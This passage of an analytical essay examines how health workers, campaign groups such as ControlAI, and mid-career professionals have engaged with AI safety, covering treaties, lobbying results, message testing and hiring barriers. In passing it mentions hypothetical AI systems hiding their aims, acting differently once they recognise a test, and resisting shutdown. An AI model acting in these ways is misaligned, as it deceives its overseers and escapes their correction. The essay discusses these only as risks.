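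Health workers would bring experience to such a treaty, because they helped negotiate the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The United States signed that treaty but never ratified it. If it did the same with an AI treaty, the treaty would achieve much less, because most frontier developers are based in the United States.

In a September 2025 article, Armitage proposed a coalition of health workers modelled on IPPNW. Its members would study how automation affects mental health, how AI-driven misinformation changes people's health behaviour and how AGI might increase biological threats. They would also explain alignment and control to politicians and the public in terms of health effects. Armitage conceded that these dangers are less "immediately visceral" than nuclear explosions. The proposal names no founding members, funding source or first campaign, all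 of which would matter more to its success than the choice of IPPNW as a model.

The most ambitious idea came from Kellis (2025), whose paper *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?* appeared in the AMA Journal of Ethics that August. The paper begins with an imaginary doctor who treats patients distressed by climate change and calls a meeting at the state medical association. When the doctor mentions estimates of how many people climate change might kill, several colleagues throw up their hands and leave.

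Devin Kellis, who also co-wrote the article on nuclear war, argues that no profession has accepted a duty to prevent human extinction and that medicine should. Kellis reasons that doctors understand how bodies fail, work in teams and train for years before they may operate, while people who set out to protect all of humanity are not required to train at all. "Extinction medicine" would have its own society, code of ethics, fellowship and journal, and many doctors would practise it as a second specialty. Kellis mentions AI only in a list of technologies that could make weapons deadlier, so an extinction specialist would have plenty to do without working on AI. Judging a claim about alignment would take considerable extra training.

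Kellis also notes that medicine stresses a doctor's duties to individual patients, while researchers on existential risk tend to count everyone's welfare equally. A doctor who leaves a clinic to work on AI has to give up duties to individual patients for a duty to everyone, which may deter even those who accept the evidence.

These three writers seem to have learned about the AI safety field mainly through its books. Armitage cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*, Faerron Guzmán cites *The Precipice*, and Kellis cites both *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Shazeda Ahmed's team had repeatedly found the same three titles when it studied the field. So the ideas had reached medical journals, although the field had built little for doctors who wanted to act on them.

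### Biosecurity as common ground

Health workers and AI safety researchers can most easily work together on biosecurity. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, includes the danger that AI will advance biology faster than people can understand or govern the results. Armitage fears that AI could help someone without legitimate access obtain a biological weapon, or help scientists design new pathogens. AI companies need to know whether a model's answer would really help an attacker, and specialists in infectious disease or laboratory safety can help them judge.

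A doctor can do this work without believing that AI will ever pursue its own goals, since a human attacker is dangerous enough. Much of the preparation, such as detecting outbreaks early and distributing vaccines quickly, will save lives whether a disease comes from nature, an accident or an attacker who used AI. The field's largest funder already supported biosecurity as well as AI safety.

However, biosecurity covers only part of the problem. Better disease surveillance would not reveal that a model was hiding its aims, and it would do little against an AI system that took over computers or money. The experts on biological weapons that AI companies need are also a small part of the health workforce, since most doctors treat patients and have never worked in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens.

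### What professional bodies discuss

Professional bodies in health mostly discuss AI as a tool for their members. ASPPH set up a task force to cover teaching, the skills of future workers, research and practice, and the policies that institutions need. Its statement mentions AGI once, among the kinds of AI that public health should help shape, and does not mention extinction. The dangers it describes are bias, inequality and loss of trust.

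The World Health Organization's guidance has a similar focus. *Global health and big data*, a commentary on it, explains that the guidance weighs the benefits of AI in clinical practice, public health and research against its risks, and that AI in health should be fair and widely available. Many sets of principles for AI and big data already existed when work on the guidance began. A 2020 analysis had found 36.

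The professions have good reason to concentrate on these questions. Armitage describes a commercial program that predicted which patients needed extra help and affected more than 200 million people in the United States. It used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how many Black patients needed help. A hospital manager can find and correct an error like this, and regulators can require others to look for it, but the manager has no obvious way to reduce the risk from AGI.

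This work still teaches people to ask what an AI system measures, who checked it and who is responsible for its mistakes, and they could later ask the same questions about a frontier model. Because ASPPH is interested in public policy, members who worry about catastrophic risk can also raise it there.

### Two encounters with the field

A few health workers have approached the AI safety community directly. Aliya Amirova, a data scientist and epidemiologist at King's College London, posted *Embracing complexity when developing and evaluating AI* on LessWrong. The essay proposed that developers borrow a method from Britain's Medical Research Council for complex interventions, measures such as a tobacco ban that work through people's behaviour and can have unexpected effects. A developer would state in advance how an AI system should affect its users, involve them in the design, test the system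 in controlled trials and keep revising it as results came in.

One reader assumed AI had written most of the essay and said the forum mostly ignores such posts. Amirova explained that she wrote academic papers for a living and had followed the standard layout of medical guidelines. The reader apologised and agreed that public health seemed a reasonable source of ideas. Another reader said the essay had "missed the mark" because it dealt with present-day tools, while people on LessWrong worry mainly about future systems with goals of their own.

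The second objection has some force, because a system that recognises a trial as a test could behave differently afterwards. Amirova answered that nobody can work out the risks of AGI by abstract reasoning alone, and asked for reading that treated alignment as a complex problem. She had difficulty partly because her text used formal headings, which medical readers trust but which made it look machine-written to a forum reader. This was a single conversation, and it had become more polite by the end.

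The other account comes from someone who was moving into AI safety after more than 20 years in public health, mostly in American federal, state and local government. Several people in the field had said that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" to be a good fit. The public health worker replied that this might be true of some government offices, but public health staff constantly face new problems with too little information or money. Many employers asked for start-up experience without recognising that people learn the same skills elsewhere.

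This is one applicant's recollection, and the applicant doesn't say who made the remarks or whether they decided any applications. If the remarks were typical, the field was rejecting people because it assumed they couldn't act under uncertainty, which is one of the main skills public health could have taught it. Only records of many applications could show how common this assumption is.

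## From 2023: public campaigns and their partners

Since 2023, campaigners have asked scientists, politicians and the public to support particular measures, for example by signing statements. This takes much less commitment than changing careers, and is open to people who do not want to work in AI safety or have been turned down by its employers.

### Three joint statements

In May 2023, the same month as the doctors' article in BMJ Global Health, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Bill Gates. Signatories had to take the risk seriously but could disagree about how extinction might happen and what governments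 should do.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. People could sign because they feared unemployment or the power of technology companies, even if they didn't expect AI to cause extinction. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and so did the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

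*Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers who lobby legislators, reports that more than 695 AI scientists and notable figures signed the 2023 statement and that the 2025 statement has more than 136,000 signatures. The totals are not comparable because anyone could sign the 2025 statement.

The third appeal came from employees of AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow the work but did not call for an immediate pause, so employees who opposed one could also sign. The signatories knew the technology first-hand and were asking for limits on their own employers.

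### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, used the CAIS statement to win over politicians. It began its British campaign in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and about three full-time staff worked on it. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes their methods.

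García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to strangers worked better than expected. The staff offered a 45-minute briefing, kept writing to people who did not reply, and tried to end each meeting by asking who else might be interested. Most of the parliamentarians they met knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot, and one MP's staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents, so few offices had anyone with time to study AI.

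García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because a parliamentarian has no reason to believe an unknown campaigner. The staff instead showed people the CAIS statement and its signatories. Some parliamentarians objected that company heads exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investment. García Martínez would answer that independent scientists had given the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak publicly.

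ControlAI then asked each parliamentarian to sign a short statement of its own. Signatories assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. On the risk of extinction, the statement only reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action, though the campaign's supporters describe it as recognising that risk. An MP who cared about national security but doubted the risk of extinction could therefore sign without contradiction.

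By mid-May 2025 the staff had briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez reports that one in three of them gave public support. Ben and Severin, who compiled a list of campaigns for volunteers to join, put it at 31 out of 70, or 44 per cent. They may have counted on a different date or included people who signed without a meeting.

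The campaign grew quickly over the following year. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts more than 160 meetings and 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of the supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the other legislatures. Some supporters signed without a meeting, so the ratio of supporters to meetings overstates how often a meeting led to a signature. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5 per cent signed.

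lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and they openly declare this conflict of interest. Their own figures support a more modest conclusion if we count only MPs:

| Campaign | What it wanted | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
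|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour, and its lead over that campaign comes from peers and members of the smaller legislatures. The other campaigns had advantages. Most voters already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. ControlAI's results are impressive for a small team campaigning on an unfamiliar subject, but not exceptional.

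Some signatories have also acted in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May.

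The campaign has had far less contact with ministers, who decide what the government proposes. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbench support can embarrass a government into acting, but it does not give campaigners a say in drafting a bill comparable to the industry's.

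ControlAI has since taken its approach abroad. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In the United States, ControlAI reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most were staff; lgonza puts the number of members at 18. ControlAI also makes a larger demand in Washington, for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

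### Marketers, students and a Swedish think tank

Public campaigns have drawn people from marketing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. It also reports that safety groups have turned to social media videos, after a decade in which their donors focused on elite institutions. Miotti told the newspaper that much of the public now gets its information from online creators.

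Seismic has worked with organisations outside the field. In June 2026 it published a survey with Futurion, a Swedish think tank founded by white-collar trade unions. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026) found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in five other countries had been a year earlier. A union body can join research like this without taking a position on extinction, because its members already have reason to care about how AI affects their jobs.

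Encode, an organisation of school and university students, works on present and future harms. Ben and Severin record that it held a bipartisan event to support laws against deepfakes, which are convincing fake images and recordings. It also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

### Whether to begin with extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction first. Gabriel Alfour, who works with ControlAI, recalls in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that people advised ControlAI to concentrate on "current issues". He thinks the 112 British lawmakers who had signed by February 2026 proved them wrong.

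*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, accepts that the message worked on politicians but argues that it fails with the general public. Its main evidence is a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a research group, ran in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they then were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as opinion.

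The entrepreneur also points out that PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more advanced AI, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest. The 136,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement would be a closer match, although they came from a much larger population.

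For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Two of the authors work at Seismic, and the others at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling, which forces a choice between messages that people might otherwise rate equally highly.

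Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last in every group.

A theme's score can also depend heavily on one message. The average for mental health fell sharply because people disliked a message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The three messages about extinction may also have been poor. A theme can also win the test without leading to action. People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The British trial and the American test are therefore better evidence that extinction is a weak opening than evidence of which subject should replace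 it.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weakness. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast a process can grow when each step speeds up the next, and respond less to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed opinions by showing a nuclear war. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

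In practice, the two sides are closer than their arguments suggest. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to begin with topics that already matter to the listener and then move to larger risks. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly recommends starting with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and mentions deepfake fraud as a real example to discuss. Both organisations lead with extinction in statements for experts and politicians, but neither recommends opening with it in everyday conversation.

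Politicians also hear the message under very different conditions from people scrolling through videos. ControlAI's staff had up to 45 minutes, a list of famous names and a specific request, and could answer objections. We therefore can't infer from their success that the same opening would work in an advertisement, or from a survey of the public that it fails in a private briefing.

Talking about extinction does not seem to crowd out other worries about AI, although the AI ethics community has feared it would. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with about 10,800 British and American participants, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms.

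### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

The entrepreneur's essay also claims that the public has become less worried about losing control of AI. It cites a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries and reports that concern fell from 67 per cent to 36 per cent in two years.

The evidence for this fall is poor. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A single round of interviews cannot show a change over two years, so the 67 per cent presumably comes from an earlier survey. The essay does not identify that survey, its respondents or its question. Seismic Foundation's announcement of the results, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), contains neither figure. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about losing control was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent in various polls,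 and they cited Seismic's survey in support.

Differences in counting can easily produce a gap of this size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 per cent of 1,509 American adults were concerned about losing oversight in mid-2025, but only 58 per cent if those who were "somewhat" concerned are excluded. If one poll counted mild concern and a later one did not, concern would appear to have fallen sharply even if nobody had changed their mind. The subject of the question also matters, because someone worried about losing human oversight may be thinking of an employer who lets software reject job applicants, not of an AI system that resists being shut down.

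General worry about AI has grown in the United States. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025 and found that worry had been increasing since its first surveys in 2023. According to Gallup, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026. People could still have become less afraid of losing control of AI while worrying more about its effects on jobs or relationships. Showing such a shift would take two surveys with the same question and similar samples.

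Seismic found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI. This supports the case against opening with extinction, whether or not fear of it has declined.

### What allies bring with them

A campaign that begins with everyday harms will attract people who want remedies for those harms. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Opponents of data centres could likewise win cheaper electricity for their town while the company installs the same computers elsewhere.

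Some people in the field fear that a popular movement would demand harmful policies. Their usual example is the environmental movement's opposition to nuclear power. Nuclear plants emit very little carbon dioxide, so activists who opposed them made it harder to replace coal and gas. They also think large movements tend to treat people in the industry as enemies and drive away the experts who could correct the movement's mistakes.

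Defenders of broad movements reply that environmental campaigning should be judged as a whole. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill credits climate advocates with helping to win funding for solar power research and stronger climate commitments. Opposition to nuclear power may have been a serious mistake within a movement that did more good than harm. We can't tell from this comparison what would happen with AI, but it shows that a large movement can still adopt bad ideas.

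The entrepreneur proposes that the public make the issue impossible for politicians to ignore and that specialists write the rules. This would help prevent technical mistakes, such as the loose definitions that experts found in a recent British AI bill. It would help less if the public wanted something specific and the specialists tried to give it something else. The entrepreneur also warns that AI safety could become one party's cause and lose the other's support, as happened with climate policy in the United States.

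People also disagree about how much the allies have in common. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance are connected to the field's fear that people will gradually lose power to AI. A reader replied in Transformer that loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers, which is not an extension of losing a job. The reader is right that the two problems need different technical solutions. But some measures, such as independent testing, could help with both, and people can support them for different reasons.

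Allies who agree on one measure also have less opportunity to adopt each other's policies than allies who merge into a single movement. McDonnell and Swayne both signed the British amendment, which proposed a specific power, without having to accept each other's views on the economy.

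## 2025 and 2026: experienced professionals and the hiring process

Many experienced professionals applied for jobs at AI safety organisations in 2025 and 2026. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Employers still complained of a shortage of senior people, and some left posts open for months.

AI safety organisations were advertising for experienced professionals. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title, and only 6 per cent were open to people at the start of their careers. The count covers public advertisements, so it misses posts that organisations fill through their contacts.

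### Two interview studies

The most detailed evidence on this puzzle comes from two interview studies that a pair of career changers published in 2026. One had run operations for small architecture and IT firms, and the other had led technology teams and taught computer science.

Their first study looked at employers. They approached about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. By publication, they had seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. They spoke to senior staff who ran operations, finance or hiring, mostly at field-building or governance organisations. The researchers asked how employers found and judged candidates and which posts were hard to fill. AI software first labelled themes in the transcripts, and the researchers then checked every label.

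The second study focused on applicants. It added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders or recruiters. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, law, government, health care and other areas. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

Both samples are small. Most of the applicants came forward after the first study appeared, so people with a grievance may have volunteered more readily than people who had found a job easily. The researchers were looking for work in the field themselves, and they started with the idea of a fellowship for people like them. They admit this bias and call their findings directional. The interviews are good evidence that certain problems occur but not of how common they are.

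### Why hundreds of applicants can be too few

AI tools have made applying so easy that a large number of applications no longer means that many people want the job. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be believable, and one found that applicants could not talk about the experience they had listed. Even an accurate CV can be a poor guide to how well someone will do the job. At one organisation, candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less relevant background did very well.

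Employers also disagree about who counts as qualified. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. But two organisations that train people for the field reported in April 2026 that a vacancy outside research often drew hundreds of applications, with at most five from people who met the core requirements. These were general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a meaningful knowledge of AI safety. Most outsiders lack that knowledge when they first apply, so part of the shortage comes from treating it as a core requirement.

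The word "senior" causes more confusion, because the field is short of two kinds of senior people. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, who wanted experienced researchers to supervise junior ones. Each supervisor can look after only a few people, so organisations with too few supervisors hire only those who need little help. A former hospital manager or diplomat cannot do that job. The field also lacks people who can run an organisation, and outsiders could help much more directly with that.

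A few vacancies remain because of internal headcount rules, which Teichman found had prevented some large organisations from hiring more staff, even though they could have supervised them.

### Knowing the right people

In the employer study, four people said their organisations usually found staff through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. A manager at a small research organisation said hiring was no longer a serious problem there, because a referral had filled the last difficult post. Referrals can thus solve one employer's hiring problem without helping anyone outside the network.

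In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025), a field-builder who writes as gergo guesses that 30 to 50 per cent of paid jobs never go through an open hiring round. Organisations ask their contacts for names, turn volunteers into employees or give a small contract to someone they met at a conference. A reader, Conor Barnes, replied that the share depends heavily on experience, and put it at more than 80 per cent for senior hires and about 20 per cent for junior ones. Neither estimate comes from a survey. If Barnes is roughly right, a professional with 20 years' experience sees a much smaller proportion of suitable jobs advertised than a recent graduate does.

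Employers sensibly rely on people they know, because someone who has worked with a candidate for six months knows more about them than an interviewer can learn in an hour. Teichman's interviewees put little weight on ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant", but they trusted an assessment from a safety researcher whose standards they already knew. A barrister's best references, however, come from judges and other barristers, and an AI safety employer has no way to tell how demanding those referees are.

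### Credentials and vocabulary

Three organisations in the applicant study admitted they found credentials from outside the field hard to assess, and nine candidates said they did not know what employers were looking for. One candidate had about 15 years' experience in digital products, but organisations could not think of a use for it. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. In a cruder case of the same problem, the public health worker heard that government staff were too rigid.

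Completing an effective altruism (EA) fellowship used to show an employer that a candidate understood the field and cared about it. According to the employer study, this credential has lost some of its value as AI safety has grown away from EA, and nothing has replaced it.

Some employers test whether candidates know the community. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really measured which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they used the right words. One recruiter was asked to look for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", but was given no definition of any of them.

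The large vocabulary that gergo advises applicants to learn includes "moral patienthood" (whose interests count morally) and "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe). The advice also covers books, newsletters, and the movement's history and best-known opponents. Applicants don't have to agree with any of the ideas. In one example, an experienced professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and failed in the first round without understanding why. The applicant told gergo, "Oh, I get it now," after going to an EA conference.

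Not every employer works this way. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo in a reply that candidates must take AI risk seriously and have thought about how soon advanced AI might arrive. He did not care whether they knew the phrase "takeoff speed", as long as they could understand the idea of very fast AI development.

Vocabulary is a poor test of whether someone cares about AI risk. A newcomer can care a great deal without knowing the terms, and someone who has read the right websites can use them fluently without caring at all. The test also favours insiders, as may have happened at the law institute's 2022 summer course, where applicants who knew about longtermism were far more likely to get a place.

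### What an application costs

An unusual CV might fail partly because recruiters spend so little time on each application. One interviewee spoke of 30 seconds, which is too short for most people to explain why 20 years in a county health department prepared them to run an AI programme. Another account gave about five minutes. One person reading 670 applications would need about five and a half hours at the faster speed and about 56 hours, or seven full working days, at the slower one.

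Together, applicants spend far more time than this. If nine in ten of the 670 applications are mostly machine-written and the other 67 applicants spend four hours each, those 67 people spend 268 hours in total, including 264 hours spent by people who do not get the job. An employer could check whether slower reading is worth the extra 50 hours by spending five minutes on each of a random sample of its rejected applications. If the sample included several good candidates, the slower reading would be worth the time.

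The later stages can be much longer. A senior professional described eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The applicant would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior post in another industry. Another applicant finished weeks of forms and tests, then found that the last interviewer did not know what the applicant had submitted. Trials that require several days in person are especially hard for people who need a visa or already have a job.

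Some of these employers did not know what they wanted. Five professionals had seen advertisements that seemed to combine all of an organisation's unfinished tasks into one job. Four had come across job titles that meant nothing in their own industry, so a specialist searching for work would probably miss the advertisements. One applicant took a work test for a different skill from the one the job description emphasised. In eight accounts, interviewers were still learning how to judge the work, and some interviewers relied heavily on AI-written questions.

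Rejected candidates seldom learn why they failed, and seven professionals complained about this. The reason affects what a candidate should do next, since lacking a skill calls for a different response from applying at a bad time. Candidates also keep quiet about bad treatment because the organisation that rejected them may later act as a reference. At least one employer has sent general feedback to everyone who left at a given stage, which takes much less work than writing individual letters. One of gergo's readers, however, recalled an interviewer who explained the rejection in detail, arranged a second call to discuss other careers and offered introductions.

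Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience, kept a record of his job search. He was 57 when he decided in 2023 to work on existential risk, and he had last applied for a job in 1994. Chapman writes in *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* that by the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, meetings with about 140 people and 21 job applications. In a later update, he was still applying and had become more interested in starting his own organisation.

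Many people cannot afford a long period of uncertainty. At least three people in the applicant study had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven could no longer justify the effort. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* asks whether the system selects people who can live with long uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. Its author had a mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn money.

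### Age, politics and reputation

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller told gergo that the essay had overlooked prejudice against older people, because younger staff often assume they are stubborn and slow to learn. He also thought organisations expected candidates to be left-leaning and atheist, although neither is logically connected to AI safety. This did not match the experience of Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and worked for the career service Successif. He had needed to learn how a younger community communicated, but found people open to his ideas when he was open to theirs. He thought AI safety non-profits were less left-leaning than other non-profits.

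Two people's experiences cannot settle whether the complaint about age is justified, but gergo's own essay gives it some support. In it, gergo predicts that employers filling senior posts will often prefer a younger person who knows the field, partly because they expect an older one to be harder to persuade. Even if employers do think this, they would be judging applicants by their age group rather than individually. Rejecting someone for that reason would also be illegal in many countries.

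The field's reputation may stop other people from applying. One reader of the employer study thought talented professionals had good reason to hesitate to join a field that depends on donations, demands complete agreement with its mission and has some volatile personalities. After the collapse of FTX and the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, a civil servant could reasonably wonder how a job connected to the movement would look to a later employer. The evidence is thin, however, and neither study could measure how many people stayed away for this reason, because both recruited people already in the field or trying to join it.

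### The case for mission alignment

Employers who insist on mission alignment, meaning that a candidate shares their view of AI risk, are trying to solve a real problem. Unlike a shop manager, who can check a decision against sales figures, an AI safety organisation may never find out whether it made a catastrophe less likely, so its staff have to choose between projects by argument. Someone running a fellowship, for example, must decide which mentors to invite and what the fellows should work on. A very capable manager with poor judgement about AI could spend a year efficiently training people for work of little use.

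This judgement is hard to pick up quickly. A former head of an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that a newcomer could reach a working level in weeks without a lot of individual teaching, which organisations rarely provide. People in the field see the world in very different ways, and a newcomer can reduce these views to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. The former head admitted making this mistake. An Open Philanthropy employee made a similar point about grantmaking in reply to gergo. A background in venture capital is useful preparation, but a grantmaker also has to know the strengths and weaknesses of many plans for reducing AI risk, which can take a long time to learn.

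A poor hire can also affect other employers, because experience at one AI safety organisation makes it easier to get a job at the next. Someone hired to do the accounts could be advising on strategy elsewhere two years later. An organisation that hires an outsider for a narrow job would not prevent this by deciding never to promote them, and that decision would be awkward for both sides.

Small organisations depend heavily on trust. If one member of a team of five rejects the plan, the others may spend much of their time arguing about it. Employers are reluctant to dismiss people, and gergo notes that funders can take a dismissal as a sign of bad management. An employee who has pretended to agree will also be unhappy and find it hard to speak honestly when a project goes wrong.

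Some people defend the obstacles to entering the field. A reader of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 essay on recruiting people in mid-career, suggested that a difficult route might usefully select for people who are really committed, though the reader accepted that family obligations also stop some committed people. A writer with long experience of choosing grant recipients worries that people admitted under lower standards may come to see membership of a field as part of their identity and press it to admit more people like them. The head of a research training programme replied that the programme's standards had risen for four years without much pressure from the people it turned away.

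### Can a professional learn enough in weeks?

Several people in the employer study argued that a competent senior professional can learn what most management jobs in AI safety require within weeks, whereas judgement, contacts and experience of running things take years to build. One organisation had hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety to manage its relations with other institutions. The employer said this person learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. The 2026 essay on mid-career recruits suggests even less preparation, with a week of reading and a weekend workshop.

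Hiring insiders also has drawbacks. In one organisation, people without a background in operations had run operations as if they were research, and colleagues had to correct the results. Elsewhere, researchers became managers out of a sense of duty and learned to lead people on the job. One six-year-old organisation had no record of how it had made its decisions, though an experienced administrator would have started keeping one long before. An interviewee who joined it had to track down former staff and ask them.

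Grantmaking is an extreme case. A critic who looked up the AI safety staff of five funders found essentially nobody with experience of making grants outside the EA world. One grantmaker working on AI governance replied that funders usually have to choose between an experienced outsider and a committed beginner, and that the beginner is often the better choice because commitment is harder to teach. The grantmaker, who had also started young, added that even people who spend years lobbying get little clear feedback about whether their work reduced the risk. That is a fair point about political judgement, but it is less convincing about routine work such as checking budgets and managing a portfolio, which grantmakers in other fields have practised for decades.

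The two sides are partly talking about different things, because caring about AI risk is not the same as knowing the field. The employer study suggests that hiring managers often assume candidates who know little about the field don't care about the risk. The arguments for mission alignment justify asking candidates how worried they are about a catastrophe and how they would choose between two projects, but not which conferences they have attended.

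How much a candidate needs to know about the field also depends on the job. Even the two training organisations that want more insiders accept that someone can do finance, law or personnel work without knowing the field. They want that knowledge mainly for work such as running programmes. gergo thinks it matters less in information security and communications than in management and strategy. Many of the people in these studies were managers, so their experience best qualifies them for the posts in which employers are least willing to accept a newcomer.

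Short contracts avoid some of this difficulty. A reader of gergo's essay connects organisations with lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience. Each lobbyist handles one project, the organisation keeps control of its strategy, and the two can part without ill feeling.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Employers could give newcomers the same problem as established staff, such as choosing which of ten proposals to fund, in the newcomers' first week and again after two months. Graders would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the newcomers caught up, the claim that they can do so in weeks would be right, at least for that kind of decision. Organisations could also record each new employee's knowledge of the field and professional experience, then check a year later how these related to performance and whether the person stayed.

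No single organisation hires enough people for this, so several would have to pool their results. Employers also see only how well the people they hired perform. If they rejected every experienced newcomer, they would never discover that some would have done well. Hiring a few borderline candidates on paid trials would give them results to compare.

### Workshops, advice and matching

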